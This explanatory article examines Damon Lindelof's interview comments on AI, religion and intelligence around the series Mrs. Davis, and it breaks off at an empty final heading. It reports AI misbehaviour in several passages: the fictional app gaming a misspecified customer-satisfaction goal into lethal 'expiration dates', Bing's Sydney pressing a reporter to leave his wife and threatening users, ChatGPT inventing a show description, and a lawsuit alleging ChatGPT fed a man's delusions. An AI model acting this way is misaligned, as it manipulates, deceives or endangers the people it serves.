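# Damon Lindelof on AI, technology and faith in the Mrs. Davis interviews

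## What is Mrs. Davis, and where did its AI come from?

*Mrs. Davis* is an eight-episode American science-fiction comedy-drama series that Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof created for the streaming service Peacock. It ran from 20 April to 18 May 2023. It follows a nun who opposes an artificial intelligence that much of humanity consults about nearly everything. OpenAI had released ChatGPT less than five months before the first episode, so journalists also asked the show's writers about real AI, which Lindelof discussed at length.

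Lindelof co-created *Lost* (2004–2010), about the survivors of a plane crash on a strange island. He then made *The Leftovers* (2014–2017), set after part of the world's population vanishes without explanation, and *Watchmen* (2019). Hernandez had written for the sitcoms *The Big Bang Theory* and *Young Sheldon*. On *Mrs. Davis* she was the showrunner, the writer responsible for the scripts and the whole production. Lindelof was co-writer and executive producer.

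### The premise

The AI, also called Mrs. Davis, is an app that users listen to through earbuds and talk to for much of the day. TechCrunch's *Let’s talk about ‘Mrs. Davis’ and the show’s wild approach to AI* (2023) puts the number of users at four billion, about half the people alive in 2023. The app claims to have ended war and fed everyone.

On screen, Mrs. Davis mostly gives users personal missions, many of them good deeds. A user who completes enough of them earns "wings". Los Angeles Review of Books' *The Saints and Algorithms of Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof’s “Mrs. Davis”* describes wings as a virtual badge that appears only inside the app but that everyone covets as a status symbol. The model was Pokémon Go, the phone game that sends players into the street to catch cartoon creatures, according to Kathryn VanArendonk, who interviewed the two writers for Vulture in *‘If That App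 Existed, It Would Replace God’* (2023). Wings are very hard to earn, but the app gives them immediately to a user who accepts an expiration date, a fixed day on which to die.

Sister Simone, played by Betty Gilpin, rejects all of this. She lives in a convent outside Reno, makes jam, and rides out to expose crooked magicians. Her parents were stage magicians until the app took the mystery out of their trade by answering every question. She also blames the app for her father's death.

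Simone will not wear an earbud, so the app has to reach her through other people. A user walks up, asks permission to "proxy", and repeats aloud what the app tells them. The audience never hears the voice either. In Alabama Public Radio's *Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof on creating the Peacock series 'Mrs. Davis'* (2023), NPR's Camila Domonoske asked what it sounded like. Hernandez said each user hears the voice they personally need, while Lindelof said he would rather not know.

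In the first episode, Simone gives in and talks to the app through a schoolteacher. It offers to shut itself off if she finds and destroys the Holy Grail, the cup of Christian legend. She sets out with Wiley, a former boyfriend who leads an underground resistance to the app, and the rest of the series follows their search.

The writers chose a grail quest because it is a very old plot. Lindelof told Domonoske that he and Hernandez liked the idea that algorithms "locked in on cliches". Software that gives people what they want tends to give them what they already know. Lindelof called the Grail the most overused MacGuffin in history (a MacGuffin is the object that everyone in a story is chasing). The app sends a great many users on quests and lets each of them feel chosen.

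### From *Mercy House* to the app

After *Watchmen*, Lindelof wanted to keep working in writers' rooms without running them. He told VanArendonk that he had asked Warner Bros., HBO and the talent agencies for scripts by people who had worked in television, had never run a show, and were "crazy enough" to want to. One of the scripts he received was Hernandez's *Mercy House*, a half-comic pilot about nuns in a ruined world raising children who are about to die. In Den of Geek's *Mrs. Davis Pits a Nun vs. a God-like AI*, Lindelof adds that the children have dates stamped on the soles of their feet. These look like an early version of the app's expiration dates, but that is an inference from the two plots, and neither writer draws the connection in those interviews.

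Hernandez's early pilot script seems to have had no AI, since Lindelof mentions none when he describes it. Hunter, in the Daily Dot's *Nuns invade SXSW*, writes that the pilot already set a nun against an AI, but this is probably a mistake. Lindelof described the script to three interviewers as a post-apocalyptic story, each time in his own words, while Hunter's version is a one-line paraphrase. Hunter also quotes Hernandez saying that she and Lindelof came up with the algorithm during their walks, which took place after he had read her pilot. Next TV's *‘Mrs. Davis’ Hatched From ‘Creative Blind Date’* is similarly imprecise, calling the script that first caught Lindelof's eye the script "for *Mrs. Davis*".

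*Mercy House* was darker than what Lindelof was looking for, but he and Hernandez wanted to make something together, and they kept the nuns. They began in earnest in March 2020, talking by phone while each walked around their own neighbourhood. They kept drifting from television to questions about the pandemic, such as whether to disinfect the groceries, whether they needed a mask to walk to the mailbox, and where to find toilet paper. Everything they heard was rumour. On one of these calls, Hernandez said she wished there were an app that would tell them what to do.

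In *The creators of ‘Mrs. Davis’ have a radical idea for AI*, by the Los Angeles Times columnist Brian Merchant, Lindelof says he replied that he wished for such an app too but would not have trusted it, because the apps on his phone were there to sell him things. He then asked what a benevolent app would look like, and "what would it take for me to trust it?" Within half an hour, by his account, they had decided that the nuns should be fighting this app, since it would end up replacing God.

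The half hour may partly come from three years of retelling. In TechCrunch's version, which has more stages, the app first sorts safe activities from unsafe ones under the current Covid rules, then gives advice on relationships and careers, and only then replaces religion. But the accounts agree on the order of events and that the AI started as an answer to ordinary confusion.

They also agree that the writers were not thinking of a chatbot. Lindelof told Merchant that the worrying headlines of the time were about Facebook and Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy that had harvested the data of millions of Facebook users, and that the fear was that companies would use such data "not only to sell us things, but to sell us ideas". This helps explain his use of the word "algorithms", by which he may mean the software that picks the next YouTube video, a voice assistant like Siri, or ChatGPT.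 He switches between these meanings without saying so.

Lindelof told VanArendonk that they wanted the app's character to be "the opposite of exoskeletons crushing human skulls", unlike the many frightening machines in film. Hernandez thought of her first- and second-grade teacher, Mrs. Davis. She told Dunlap, in *Peacock sci-fi series ‘Mrs. Davis’ premieres at SXSW*, that there were thirty or forty children in the class, yet "I felt like she was just teaching me." The app took its name from the teacher and its manner from this individual attention, which personalised software also tries to provide. In Rotten Tomatoes' *Betty Gilpin & Co. on Deciphering Mrs. Davis*, Hernandez recalls a benevolent presence who would also "drop the hammer" on children who stepped out of line.

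### Whose show it is

Lindelof and Hernandez shared the work on the series more evenly than critics tended to suggest. Berman (2023), reviewing it for Time, thought it might be "the most prototypically Damon Lindelof show of his career". But Warner Bros.'s *"Mrs. Davis" Receives New Series Order from Peacock* (2021) already names Hernandez as showrunner, with Lindelof as her co-writer. Each is credited on the scripts of three of the eight episodes, Lindelof on the first, third and last.

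Lindelof played down his part, partly out of good manners. He compared himself to an athlete who retires into coaching. He also spoke to Domonoske of building an aeroplane that Hernandez could pilot, and Hernandez said Lindelof had been "the best flight attendant". But the origin story largely supports him. Hernandez came up with the nuns, the wish for an app and the schoolteacher. At that stage, Lindelof contributed the distrust and the question that followed from it.

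Hernandez told TechCrunch that she and Lindelof deliberately hired writers whose backgrounds differed from their own. Nadra Widatalla came from gaming. Jonny Sun, a doctoral candidate at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology who had worked on machine learning, wrote for several episodes and built the program that generated the episode titles. So although Lindelof did not make machine-learning systems himself, he had been around people who did well before he had to answer questions about ChatGPT.

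### The calendar

| Date | Event |
|---|---|
| March 2020 | Hernandez and Lindelof develop the idea by phone |
| 27 May 2021 | Peacock orders ten episodes, later eight |
| March 2022 | Casting begins with Gilpin |
| August 2022 | Filming is under way |
| 30 November 2022 | OpenAI releases ChatGPT, with the scripts already finished |
| 14 March 2023 | The first two episodes premiere at SXSW, a festival in Austin, Texas |
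| 20 April 2023 | Peacock releases the first four episodes |
| 2 May 2023 | The Writers Guild of America goes on strike |
| 18 May 2023 | The finale appears |

The claim that the scripts came before ChatGPT relies on Hernandez's account. In *'Mrs. Davis' writers created their own AI algorithm*, Weiss reports Hernandez's relief that the chatbot became famous only after the writers had turned everything in; otherwise, she said, "we wouldn't have gotten anything done". The production dates are consistent with this, as is Gilpin's memory, in Digital Trends' *Betty Gilpin and Damon Lindelof on their wild new sci-fi show*, that AI was much less in the headlines during filming. The writers came up with the show about two years and eight months before ChatGPT, slightly less than the three years TechCrunch states.

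Peacock's publicity, which Drop the Spotlight reproduced, gives the festival premiere as Tuesday 14 March at the Stateside Theater. Dunlap, who was on the red carpet, also says it was on the Tuesday, though some listings give 11 March.

The writers' strike began between the fifth and sixth episodes, and limits on the use of AI were among the main demands. During the strike, Primetimer read the series as a story by people with reason to dislike the technology. That reading is reasonable, but it cannot have been the plan in 2020. The scripts reflect what Lindelof and Hernandez imagined before the public had a chatbot to compare it with. Lindelof gave the interviews later, and in them he was reacting to ChatGPT when it was a few months old.

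### The interviews

Lindelof made almost all his comments on the subject that spring while promoting a television series. Lussier discloses in *How Damon Lindelof and Tara Hernandez Found the Line With Mrs. Davis* that Peacock asked for all questions to be about the show. Each reporter had a short slot in what Johnston calls a "whirlwind round" of interviews in *Mrs. Davis Has Something Important to Say About the Dangers of AI*. Johnston had asked ChatGPT to write some of the questions, then found that other journalists had done the same. A festival programmer had already done so in Austin, according to InsideHook's *The 10 Best Movies and TV Shows at SXSW 2023* (2023). Writers give quick answers under these conditions, and real AI did not always come up. Lindelof and Hernandez's conversation with Collider is nearly all about storytelling and favourite scenes.

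Many of the answers are jokes. When Lindelof was asked at the Austin premiere what had inspired the show, he said "microdosing". That answer is easy to discount, but others are harder because he likes to make serious points by exaggerating for comic effect, and print loses his tone of voice. Bullard, in *Can AI be evil?*, marks one such line with "he joked".

Lindelof and Hernandez usually sat side by side in the interviews, but one's silence did not necessarily mean agreement with the other. Bullard found Hernandez the more hopeful of the two. Hernandez said she believed in people's ability to make good decisions, and that "we'll be okay" so long as they regulate themselves.

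The sources also differ in how directly they report Lindelof's words. Digital Trends states that it cut its interview for length and clarity. The NPR transcript carries a warning that a contractor made it in a hurry and that the audio is the authoritative record. Rotten Tomatoes quoted single sentences from Lindelof in a feature mostly about the cast. Weiss and Bullard both wrote for SYFY Wire, which shared a parent company with Peacock, and repeated remarks Lindelof had made to The Hollywood Reporter.

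The fact that Lindelof repeated a point is only weak evidence of what he thought, since people on a press tour reuse their material. Johnston's piece and the Rotten Tomatoes feature both give the same two examples, an AI that wins at the quiz show *Jeopardy!* and one that passes the bar exam. Hunter's article and Peacock's publicity release contain an identical quotation from him. Each pair is better counted as one repeated statement than as two independent ones.

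Podcasts gave Lindelof and Hernandez the most time to talk. The Ringer's *Damon Lindelof and Tara Hernandez on the Making of ‘Mrs. Davis’* (2023), an episode of The Watch dated 27 April, runs for about an hour. According to its listing, about twelve minutes are about why they put artificial intelligence and religion in the same story.

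## Why did Lindelof say an algorithm could replace God?

Lindelof thought people turn to religion to find out what to do. An app that answered their questions well enough would therefore compete with religion, and in *‘If That App Existed, It Would Replace God’* he said it "would ultimately replace God". In other interviews that spring, he gave two more reasons for thinking religion was under threat. Data might refute religious beliefs, and a chatbot might claim to be Jesus. He tended to treat these claims as one, although each could be true without the others.

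### An app with better answers

Lindelof explained more fully why an algorithm could replace God in the Peabody Awards' 2024 podcast episode *WDTB Episode 1, Damon Lindelof*. He said that a church, a rabbi or an imam normally tells people what to do, and that a sophisticated enough app "would actually beat religion" because it would do the same job better, much as Amazon put bookshops out of business.

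The comparison with Amazon supports a weaker claim than the one Lindelof had made in 2023. Amazon put bookshops out of business, but people kept reading books. An app could likewise empty churches without changing people's belief in God.

The argument also assumes that religion mainly provides advice, but elsewhere in the podcast Lindelof credited it with much more. He said institutions like Simone's convent put suffering in context, give it a meaning and then ease it. When someone dies, he said, religion is "still the only game in town" for telling the survivors what to do next. He thought the cure for loneliness was community, which he had already said in 2023 that software could not supply. In Culturess' *Tara Hernandez and Damon Lindelof use Mrs. Davis to question human connection* (2023), he distinguishes using a phone to talk to somebody from scrolling or playing Wordle, which he counts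 as dealing with an algorithm. So by his own account, an app might take over religion's role of giving advice but would struggle to provide community or help people after a death.

One subplot in the series applies this idea to the pope. According to Sojourners, he asks the app for guidance after an unsatisfying spiritual experience, and goes to prison for it while an impostor takes his place. Simone's Mother Superior sees no rivalry between God and the algorithm, which she trusts to further God's will.

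Real churches face a version of her problem. Members of four American denominations, which have 12 million members between them, met in Nashville in August 2026 to discuss AI. According to Deseret News' *How should Christians think about AI* (2026), they asked how anyone's faith would form if people handed prayer, scripture study and sermon writing over to software. These churches were worried about a tool their own members were using, rather than the outside competitor Lindelof had imagined.

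People take religious questions to chatbots. Rabey (2026), in *New Jesus avatar joins AI-powered religious app boom*, repeats a figure of 70 million such questions a week for ChatGPT alone, 22 million of them about how to interpret religious texts. That is weak evidence that algorithms are replacing God, since a person who asks what a psalm means may be preparing for a Bible class.

Axios' *AI stumbles on questions of faith* (2026) reports three more directly relevant studies from a consortium of American universities. The researchers asked 1,125 adults in the United States whether they expected religion to come up in answers to moral and personal questions, and compared their expectations with AI models' answers. People expected religion in 45% to 59% of answers, depending on the topic, and the models mentioned it in 5% to 16%. On grief, the area that Lindelof thought still belonged only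 to religion, the figures were 59% and 16%. David Wingate, a computer scientist at Brigham Young University, said the models encouraged people to talk to parents, teachers, friends and therapists "but not with a pastor, a rabbi, an imam".

This looks like a subtle form of what Lindelof described, since a mourner can get a complete answer that doesn't mention clergy. But the studies measured what the models wrote and did not track whether anyone stopped going to church.

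### Data against doctrine

Lindelof's second reason was that technology might begin to disprove the tenets of people's faiths, which he thought became more likely as the amount of data grew. He told Rotten Tomatoes that nuns believe quite literally in "religious magic", and that technology was "on a direct collision course to dispel" it.

This rivalry is different from the one involving Amazon. An app could replace churches if people found it more useful, even if everything the churches taught were true. Disproving those teachings wouldn't depend on people using an app.

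This is the weakest of his claims. He didn't say which tenet or what kind of data he meant. Evidence can count against a religion's historical statements, but it is hard to think of data that would settle whether God forgives sins. Belief can also survive contrary evidence. In 1988, radiocarbon dating placed the Shroud of Turin, which some Christians believe is Jesus's burial cloth, in the Middle Ages. In November 2026, a company called Jesus Interactive announced an AI avatar, and Rabey reports that the company built the avatar's face from images on the shroud.

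Chatbots don't always take the sceptical side either. The Christian Post's *Grok AI chatbot affirms divinity of Christ, citing historical record* (2026) reports that Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI, attracted attention in October 2026 by affirming that Jesus was divine and citing the historical record. Neither that answer nor a denial would prove whether he was.

The plot also contradicts Lindelof on this point. In the Los Angeles Review of Books, Nicholas Russell points out that the series takes Jesus's divinity as a given. Simone is married to him and visits him in a diner that only the faithful can enter. The app has dispelled only the stage magic that Simone's parents practised.

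Gilpin, whose father was an Episcopal priest, worried more about what proof would do to faith than about disproof. "What is your faith if you are given proof?" she asked in her interview with Digital Trends. Simone risks nothing by believing in Jesus because she meets him in person, but her Mother Superior does take a risk. Gilpin told Rotten Tomatoes that faith could be "pure and beautiful and inexplicable", whereas an AI that supplies all the answers keeps its user in "a feedback loop of validation". She thought this loop cut people off from faith, which would mean that software could do religion a lot of harm without refuting its doctrines.

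She said she had an aversion to both the church as an institution and the internet, because both began with people who wanted to ask big questions and connect with one another but ended up giving people answers and keeping them apart.

### A chatbot that says it is Jesus

Lindelof asked Den of Geek how close the world was to "a viable artificial intelligence saying it's Jesus". He said such a program could take in all of scripture and tell people what Jesus would do, "and that's scary".

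Lindelof's description was very close to real Jesus chatbots. Anné Verhoef, a philosopher at North-West University in South Africa, tested five of the most popular ones for *Artificial intelligence Jesus chatbots’ challenge for theology*. North-West University's *The new artificial intelligence gospel* reports that they speak in the first person as God. Private companies build them and no church endorses them. Most are free and full of advertising, and Verhoef finds it hard to tell whether they are about religion or "just milking money from the faithful", as quoted in ZME Science's *Millions of users are turning to AI Jesus for guidance*. The size of the audience is uncertain, since that headline refers to millions of users and the Daily Maverick (2025) version of Verhoef's own essay refers to thousands. Jesus Interactive fits Lindelof's description closely, with answers drawn from the King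 James Bible and leading commentaries. Its president, Alizabeth James, says that the avatar "isn't a theological claim" and calls it a doorway to "the real Jesus". Lindelof was therefore right that a program could imitate Jesus, but these sources do not establish whether people grant such programs any of Jesus's authority.

Some religious teachers doubt that an algorithm could replace God. In *They look like religious teachers. But they're AI*, Anis (2026) reports on AI-made clergy with audiences in the millions. Swami Sarvapriyananda, a Hindu monk quoted in the article, says AI may help with information and training but "it can't actually transmit spirituality".

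### How the show makes the app godlike

The app in *Mrs. Davis* never says it is God, so the writers had to suggest the likeness, largely through its proxies, the people who speak for it. Lindelof told NPR, in the interview on Alabama Public Radio, that he was thinking of how God "proxied" in the Bible, when Moses comes down and reports what God has told him everyone should do. He kept the app's voice from the audience for the same reason, saying that "a little bit of mystery goes a long way."

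The parallel with Moses is loose. He was one man, and the Israelites could not check his account by listening to God themselves. In the show, almost anyone will relay the app's words on request, and Simone could hear the app directly through an earbud whenever she liked. She refuses a relationship that is open to her, so she is more like a heretic than like the Israelites waiting at the foot of the mountain.

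The app also tells its users that they have been chosen. Lindelof was partly making fun of his own trade, and he admitted to NPR that he was as guilty as anyone of writing heroes like Neo, Harry Potter and Katniss Everdeen. "What if Mrs. Davis was telling everyone that they're the chosen one?" he asked. Being chosen is an old religious idea that normally depends on most people not being chosen. The app can tell everyone they are chosen because it speaks to each user privately. It also has business reasons for picking Simone. In the Los Angeles Times, Merchant explains that the app creates "main characters" to keep other users engrossed, and a nun who hates AI makes good content.

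A later lawsuit alleges roughly what the writers had invented as satire, a private voice telling one person that he is the chosen one. *ChatGPT Allegedly Told a Man Experiencing Delusions That He Was Jesus* (Prada, 2026) reports that a California man is suing OpenAI, alleging that ChatGPT reinforced his religious delusions during a manic episode that preceded a suicide attempt. No court had ruled on the allegation when Prada wrote.

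Users call the app "she", and Simone corrects them to "it" every time. One resistance leader complains that nobody calls Facebook "Doug". In some countries the app's name is a word for mother, and the Spanish call it Madonna. Lindelof told NPR that people give some degree of personhood to any technology they come to rely on. He thought this had not quite happened with Siri and Alexa, because everyone uses the same ones and so nobody has a relationship with them. He changed his mind after a chatbot told a New York Times reporter it loved him. He called it ChatGPT, but it was Microsoft's Bing chatbot, which ran on an OpenAI model.

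Lindelof expected real AI to take the form of many systems rather than a single god. At the Austin festival, Bullard records, he predicted "hundreds of millions of different algorithms", each with its own persona, from kindergarten teacher to drill sergeant. The app in the show falls between the two, since it is one system that adopts a different voice for each user. Rival assistants with different owners would have no common source of commands and would lack much of what makes the app resemble God.

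### The magician's force

In a force, a magician makes a spectator pick a particular card while the spectator believes the choice was free. Lindelof asked in the Los Angeles Times whether algorithms do the same, so that decisions that feel like ours are "actually generated algorithmically". Users of a recommendation feed do choose, but from options that someone else has selected, usually for their own benefit rather than the user's. Lindelof had distrusted the apps on his phone for this reason.

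The comparison exaggerates, because a successful force determines which card the spectator will take, while a feed only makes some choices more likely, and the user can close it. Lindelof was also objecting both that the choice is not free and that it serves someone else. Only the first objection would apply to an app that firmly steered people towards their own good. In the 2024 podcast he gave the examples of navigation systems and dating apps, and said that people were "slowly but surely ceding" decisions to algorithms. By then he was mainly asking whether the algorithms acted in people's interests, to which he answered, "Lord, I hope so."

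The doctrine of predestination poses a similar puzzle, because it holds that God has already decided who will be saved, although people still experience their lives as a series of choices. Merchant remarks in passing that other structures forced people's decisions long before consumer technology did. Sojourners asks whether the resistance to the app might also be playing a predetermined role. Believers in predestination can accept the loss of control as part of trusting God, since they don't think he profits from it. Users have less reason to trust a company that may be selling their attention to advertisers.

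Pope Leo XIV has raised a related concern. Axios reports that he warned in his May 2026 encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, that AI could erode human judgment.

### Is obeying the app a kind of belief?

Reason's *Mrs. Davis Tests the Limits of Science and Faith* asks whether any sufficiently advanced algorithm will inevitably "mirror humanity's conception of God". Like God, the app knows nearly everything about everyone, is always there, and seems to work miracles. Russell's essay in the Los Angeles Review of Books attributes the knowledge to surveillance and the miracles to the unseen labour of users completing their quests.

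But the app can resemble God without its users having faith in it. Most of what they do is closer to following a navigation system, which people obey because it has worked before. Russell, who is Catholic, describes God as "silent, diffuse, absent", so believers have to keep renewing their trust through doubt. The app answers at once, so its users never have to wonder whether it is present. He adds that people find holy guidance by turning towards one another, and that someone who talks to the app is dealing with commands that a person once wrote.

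The expiration date is the hard case for this view, since a user who accepts one looks a lot like a martyr. But the app gives users their reward in advance, while a martyr dies for something that has not arrived and may never arrive. The users are still making a trade, though a terrible one. Their devotion is real, but it does not need much faith in the religious sense.

Hernandez's description of the app's power fits this reading. She said in *‘If That App Existed, It Would Replace God’* that people would "willingly surrender themselves" to it, and that it would not turn them into sheep. People can surrender to something because it is pleasant and useful, without believing anything about what it is.

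### A kinder voice

Lindelof was only partly on the nun's side. "We love tech, we need tech," he said in Austin, according to Hunter, before adding that people also needed a champion to push back against it. By 2024 he was openly critical of religious institutions. He told the Peabody Awards podcast that they tend to look the other way when a whole race of people is oppressed, and that an institution becomes oppressive itself once it depends on money and power. He felt closer to Buddhism than to the monotheistic religions, but he said those religions made people feel better, and he did not want to criticize one that was working for somebody.

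He judged AI by the same standard. If ChatGPT became a voice in people's ears that made them feel better about existing, and was more inclusive and less judgmental than the voice of the churches, he said, "Then, I embrace it." In 2023 the nuns had to fight the app because it would replace God. A year later he could imagine welcoming the replacement, provided it was kind. He did not explain how a user would tell kindness from flattery, although he had complained in 2023 that an algorithm could only tell people what it thought they wanted to hear.

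## How intelligent did Lindelof think AI was, and did ChatGPT change his mind?

Lindelof thought AI was powerful but not intelligent. In the same weeks that he described an app that could replace God, he told Johnston that people still did not understand that artificial intelligence was "really stupid". ChatGPT made him more worried about AI, but he kept calling it stupid after seeing what it could do.

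### Good at *Jeopardy!*

Lindelof mainly argued that software can excel at a task without being intelligent. He said an AI built to win *Jeopardy!*, pass the bar exam or perform surgery would do it very well. He told Rotten Tomatoes that this made algorithms "incredibly sophisticated", but that such tasks were "all they're good at". In a Hollywood Reporter interview that Weiss quotes, he said a chatbot asked for anything outside its programming will reveal itself to be an idiot.

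That is a fair description of older AI. IBM built Watson, which beat two *Jeopardy!* champions in 2011, to play that game. The bar exam was a worse example of a narrow skill. On 14 March 2023, the day *Mrs. Davis* premiered in Austin, OpenAI released GPT-4 and reported that it had passed a simulated bar exam. GPT-4 wasn't built specifically for legal work, and it could also write computer code and answer biology questions, so its exam result was already evidence that AI was becoming more general.

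Johnston's article includes a more modest counterexample from Jake McDorman, who plays Wiley. McDorman had used AI to help him install a soundbar. At dinner with his agents, he asked it for a short biography of one of them, then for the same biography as a fairy tale. He compared AI to an overqualified assistant.

Johnston had less luck with ChatGPT, which kept describing *Mrs. Davis* as a "multigenerational family drama". This was partly because most of ChatGPT's training text dated from before late 2021, when little had been written about the series. But ChatGPT made up a description when it could have said it lacked the information, which is closer to what Lindelof meant by stupidity.

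He also found algorithms literal and humourless. JoBlo, a film and television news site, quotes him telling The Hollywood Reporter, again, that they get confused where fiction and nonfiction diverge. He said it was hard to teach one to tell a joke or to understand why a joke was funny. This delighted him and Hernandez. She compared AI to a toddler trying to form sentences, which she found cute, but said a two-year-old who could read the dictionary perfectly would be "terrifying".

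### The cheeseburger

Lindelof's other argument, which he made to Rotten Tomatoes, was that algorithms lack "the one thing that we all have had", a life on this planet. He explained why that mattered in the Los Angeles Times with the example of the world's greatest cheeseburger. A human has to make it, he said, before somebody can write a program to replicate the idea. He argued that inventing it takes creativity and testing by people who can taste it, and that an AI will never taste a cheeseburger.

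Software can't taste, but it could still come up with a burger recipe that nobody had tried. A program could propose recipes, collect scores from human tasters and use them to improve the next batch.

Others shared his view that AI could only copy. In WFAE's *Striking Hollywood scribes ponder AI in the writer's room*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus says that chatbots regurgitate what they have seen, with synonyms and paraphrases. Daily Dot (2023) reports that Charlie Brooker, the creator of *Black Mirror*, asked ChatGPT for an episode of his own show and got something that looked plausible at first glance but terrible on a second look. But Matt Nix, another television writer, told WFAE that a single request tends to produce the most clichéd idea, while asking for five forces the program to offer less likely ones. Some of the staleness that Lindelof attributed to algorithms may therefore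 have come from how people were using them.

### Larry Bel-Air

The writers generated their episode titles with a small AI program that amused them. It called itself Larry Bel-Air, and Weiss reports that nobody knew why. At a panel in Austin, covered in Looper's *Mrs. Davis* article, Lindelof said they had agreed to keep any title it generated, as long as it was appropriate. The program struggled to produce conventional titles. The seventh episode is called "Great Gatsby: 2001: A Space Odyssey", and IMDb also lists "Zwei Sie Piel mit Seitung Sie Wirtschaftung", which is mostly mock German.

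These titles are funny, but they are poor evidence about AI. Golden Globes' *Mrs. Davis* feature says that the production "corrupted" the results to make them sound more like a machine. This is hard to reconcile with the promise to keep whatever the program produced, and it means that some of the incompetence was deliberate. Weiss also describes the program as rudimentary, so its mistakes could not show what ChatGPT could do. JoBlo writes that the algorithm drove the writing of the show, but the other accounts say only that it supplied titles.

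### A chicken-wing app takes over the world

The finale reveals that the app is stupid. Simone goes to an address that a proxy blurted out when she mentioned her mother, and meets Joy, the programmer who created the app. Joy designed it for Buffalo Wild Wings, a real American chain of sports bars. In a flashback, she pitches the executives an app that would reward acts of service, to help people instead of harming them, but they turn it down.

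The app's strangest habits come from the restaurant business. *Mrs. Davis Perfected the Mystery Box Show* (Johnston, 2023) quotes the opening of the employee manual in the show: "100% customer satisfaction is our Holy Grail." Joy guesses that the code realised total satisfaction was impossible and is "gaming for that" by getting rid of the Grail. The wings that users covet are chicken wings, and the expiration dates come from coupons. "This is so dumb," Simone says, and Joy agrees that algorithms are "super dumb".

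The company agreed to all this. Lindelof told Connolly, in *How the Mrs. Davis Finale Got Its Wings*, that he and Hernandez had been more nervous about meeting its management than about pitching the series. The writers then went through its employee handbook for details to hide in the scripts, such as the app's free birthday gifts. They kept trying to include blue cheese but decided it would reveal the secret.

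AI researchers would recognise the app's problem as a misspecified objective, meaning that its goal differs from what its makers wanted, so pursuing it well produces bad results. Joy wanted to help people, but the app's code pursues customer satisfaction, and people can be satisfied with something that harms them. The manual asks for 100% satisfaction, which no business can achieve. A human employee would understand "Holy Grail" as a figure of speech, but the app connects its impossible target to an actual cup, which it sets out to destroy.

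The expiration dates go wrong in a similar way. A coupon's date limits an offer and hurries the customer along, but the app applies the date to the customer's life. A user who wants wings quickly gets them and is satisfied, and because the app's goal covers only satisfaction, the death doesn't count as a loss.

Making the app more intelligent would fix only some of this. Misreading a slogan is a failure of understanding, and in 2023 ChatGPT could already explain what people mean when they call something their holy grail. But a more intelligent app that still pursued satisfaction would get better at satisfying people, including those who wanted things that were bad for them. The app is already very capable. It has billions of users and says there are no more wars. Lindelof used the same word for the app and for chatbots, but the app is "dumb" because it doesn't understand what its goal is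 for, whereas he called chatbots idiots because they failed at what people asked them to do.

Lindelof told Connolly that people attribute great power to technology "like Skynet", the murderous computer network in the *Terminator* films, but that corporations always build algorithms "in order to sell us something". He therefore thought the app's origin had to involve selling something, preferably something goofy. He compared the joke to Dumb Starbucks, a parody coffee shop that the comedian Nathan Fielder opened for his television show. He did not describe the ending as a misspecified objective. Gilpin called the app a "robot puppy" that wants to make people happy and tell them what they want to hear.

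"Always" is an exaggeration, since one of his own writers built Larry Bel-Air to name episodes. But his commercial explanation fits the misspecified objective well, because a company is likely to give software a goal that suits the company, and a restaurant would choose customer satisfaction.

Johnston thinks the show uses the silly origin to explain why AI "isn't the looming threat people think it is". That doesn't follow from the plot, because getting expiration dates from a chicken-wing coupon doesn't make the users who accept them any safer.

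### What he said about ChatGPT, month by month

In March 2023, Lindelof told The Hollywood Reporter that he and Hernandez had wondered whether chatbots were "challenging our thesis", because the first articles about how stupid they were had begun to appear. Weiss thought he sounded relieved. Lindelof's remark is odd because those articles supported his finale, which depends on the algorithm being dumb. He may have been protecting the surprise, which was still two months away.

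On the red carpet at the premiere, Dunlap asked Lindelof whether public concern about AI had shaped the series. Lindelof said the writers had swung between excitement, particularly about the art that AI was starting to make, and real worry about how people would use it and how reliant on it they would become. They were worried "even more so now" than when they had started. Hunter reports that he told an audience at the same festival that he was "cautiously entertained" by AI. He also called chatbots idiots within the same few days.

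In April, Lindelof seemed to be enjoying himself when he told NPR, in the interview on Alabama Public Radio, that ChatGPT had begun threatening New York Times reporters and telling them that it loved them more than their wives did. His reaction was "OK, now we're talking." The reporter was Kevin Roose, a technology columnist, who published his conversation with Microsoft's Bing chatbot in February 2023. The chatbot called itself Sydney, declared its love for him and urged him to leave his wife. The threats seem to come from other users' conversations with Bing that month. The incident counts against Lindelof's claim to Rotten Tomatoes that an algorithm can only say "what it thinks you want to hear", because Sydney kept returning to its love for Roose after he tried to change the subject.

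He was less cheerful after the fourth episode. JoBlo quotes him as saying that he and Hernandez hadn't wanted to be "this predictive", and that "Pandora's box is certainly open."

In May, the week before the finale, Entertainment Weekly reported that Lindelof's view of AI had become more negative since he began working on the series. He and Hernandez had started out thinking algorithms were rather dumb. Now he was asking who would be next after AI eliminated the apprentice's job. He probably meant junior writers, since the article then discussed how creative people would use AI. He may have said this before the writers' strike began on 2 May, as was the case with his remarks to Connolly, so he wasn't necessarily reacting to the strike.

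Lindelof told Dunlap that he and the others were "really worried" while they were making the show. But in 2024 he told the Peabody Awards podcast that they had written it when they "weren't that worried yet" and AI seemed "silly and inept". Dunlap's interview is closer to the events, but people promoting a show about a dangerous AI have a reason to say they saw the danger early. The two accounts are partly consistent if he worried about people's reliance on AI from the start and about AI's abilities only later.

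On the whole, Lindelof thought that AI was stupid and that people would hand their lives over to it anyway, and ChatGPT strengthened the second view. The two views are compatible because people can come to depend on a machine that understands nothing. In the Golden Globes feature, he even wondered whether technology could become better than parents or best friends at making people feel seen. His fear about apprentices is the best evidence that he changed his mind about AI's intelligence, since it suggests that AI could do a beginner's work. But AI wouldn't need to be clever to replace beginners if employers were willing to accept poor work to save money.

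### The strike

Striking writers had the same fear. Lanett Tachel, a television writer who had read a script by ChatGPT, told WFAE that it understood structure but had "no depth" and could not handle certain jokes. She still worried that studios would hire fewer writers and have them fix what machines had written.

The Writers Guild wanted to ban studios from using AI to write or rewrite scripts, or to produce source material for writers to adapt. It also wanted to keep its members' work out of AI training. The studios replied that the subject needed more discussion and that the existing contract already defined a writer as a person. According to Fortune (2023), they offered the guild an annual meeting about AI.

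The guild got much more than a meeting in the contract that ended the strike in September 2023. AI output does not count as literary or source material under the contract, so a studio can't use it to reduce a writer's credit. Companies can't make writers use AI, and they have to tell writers when material they give them was generated by it. The two sides did not settle the question of training AI on writers' work. The contract also set minimum sizes for many writers' rooms, which probably helped Lindelof's apprentices more than the AI clauses did.

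WFAE's strike report cites *Mrs. Davis* as an example of writers embracing AI as a tool, because of its episode titles and a promotional video. In the video, Hernandez and Lindelof type words such as "nun" and "resistance" into an image generator.

### What has happened to his claims since

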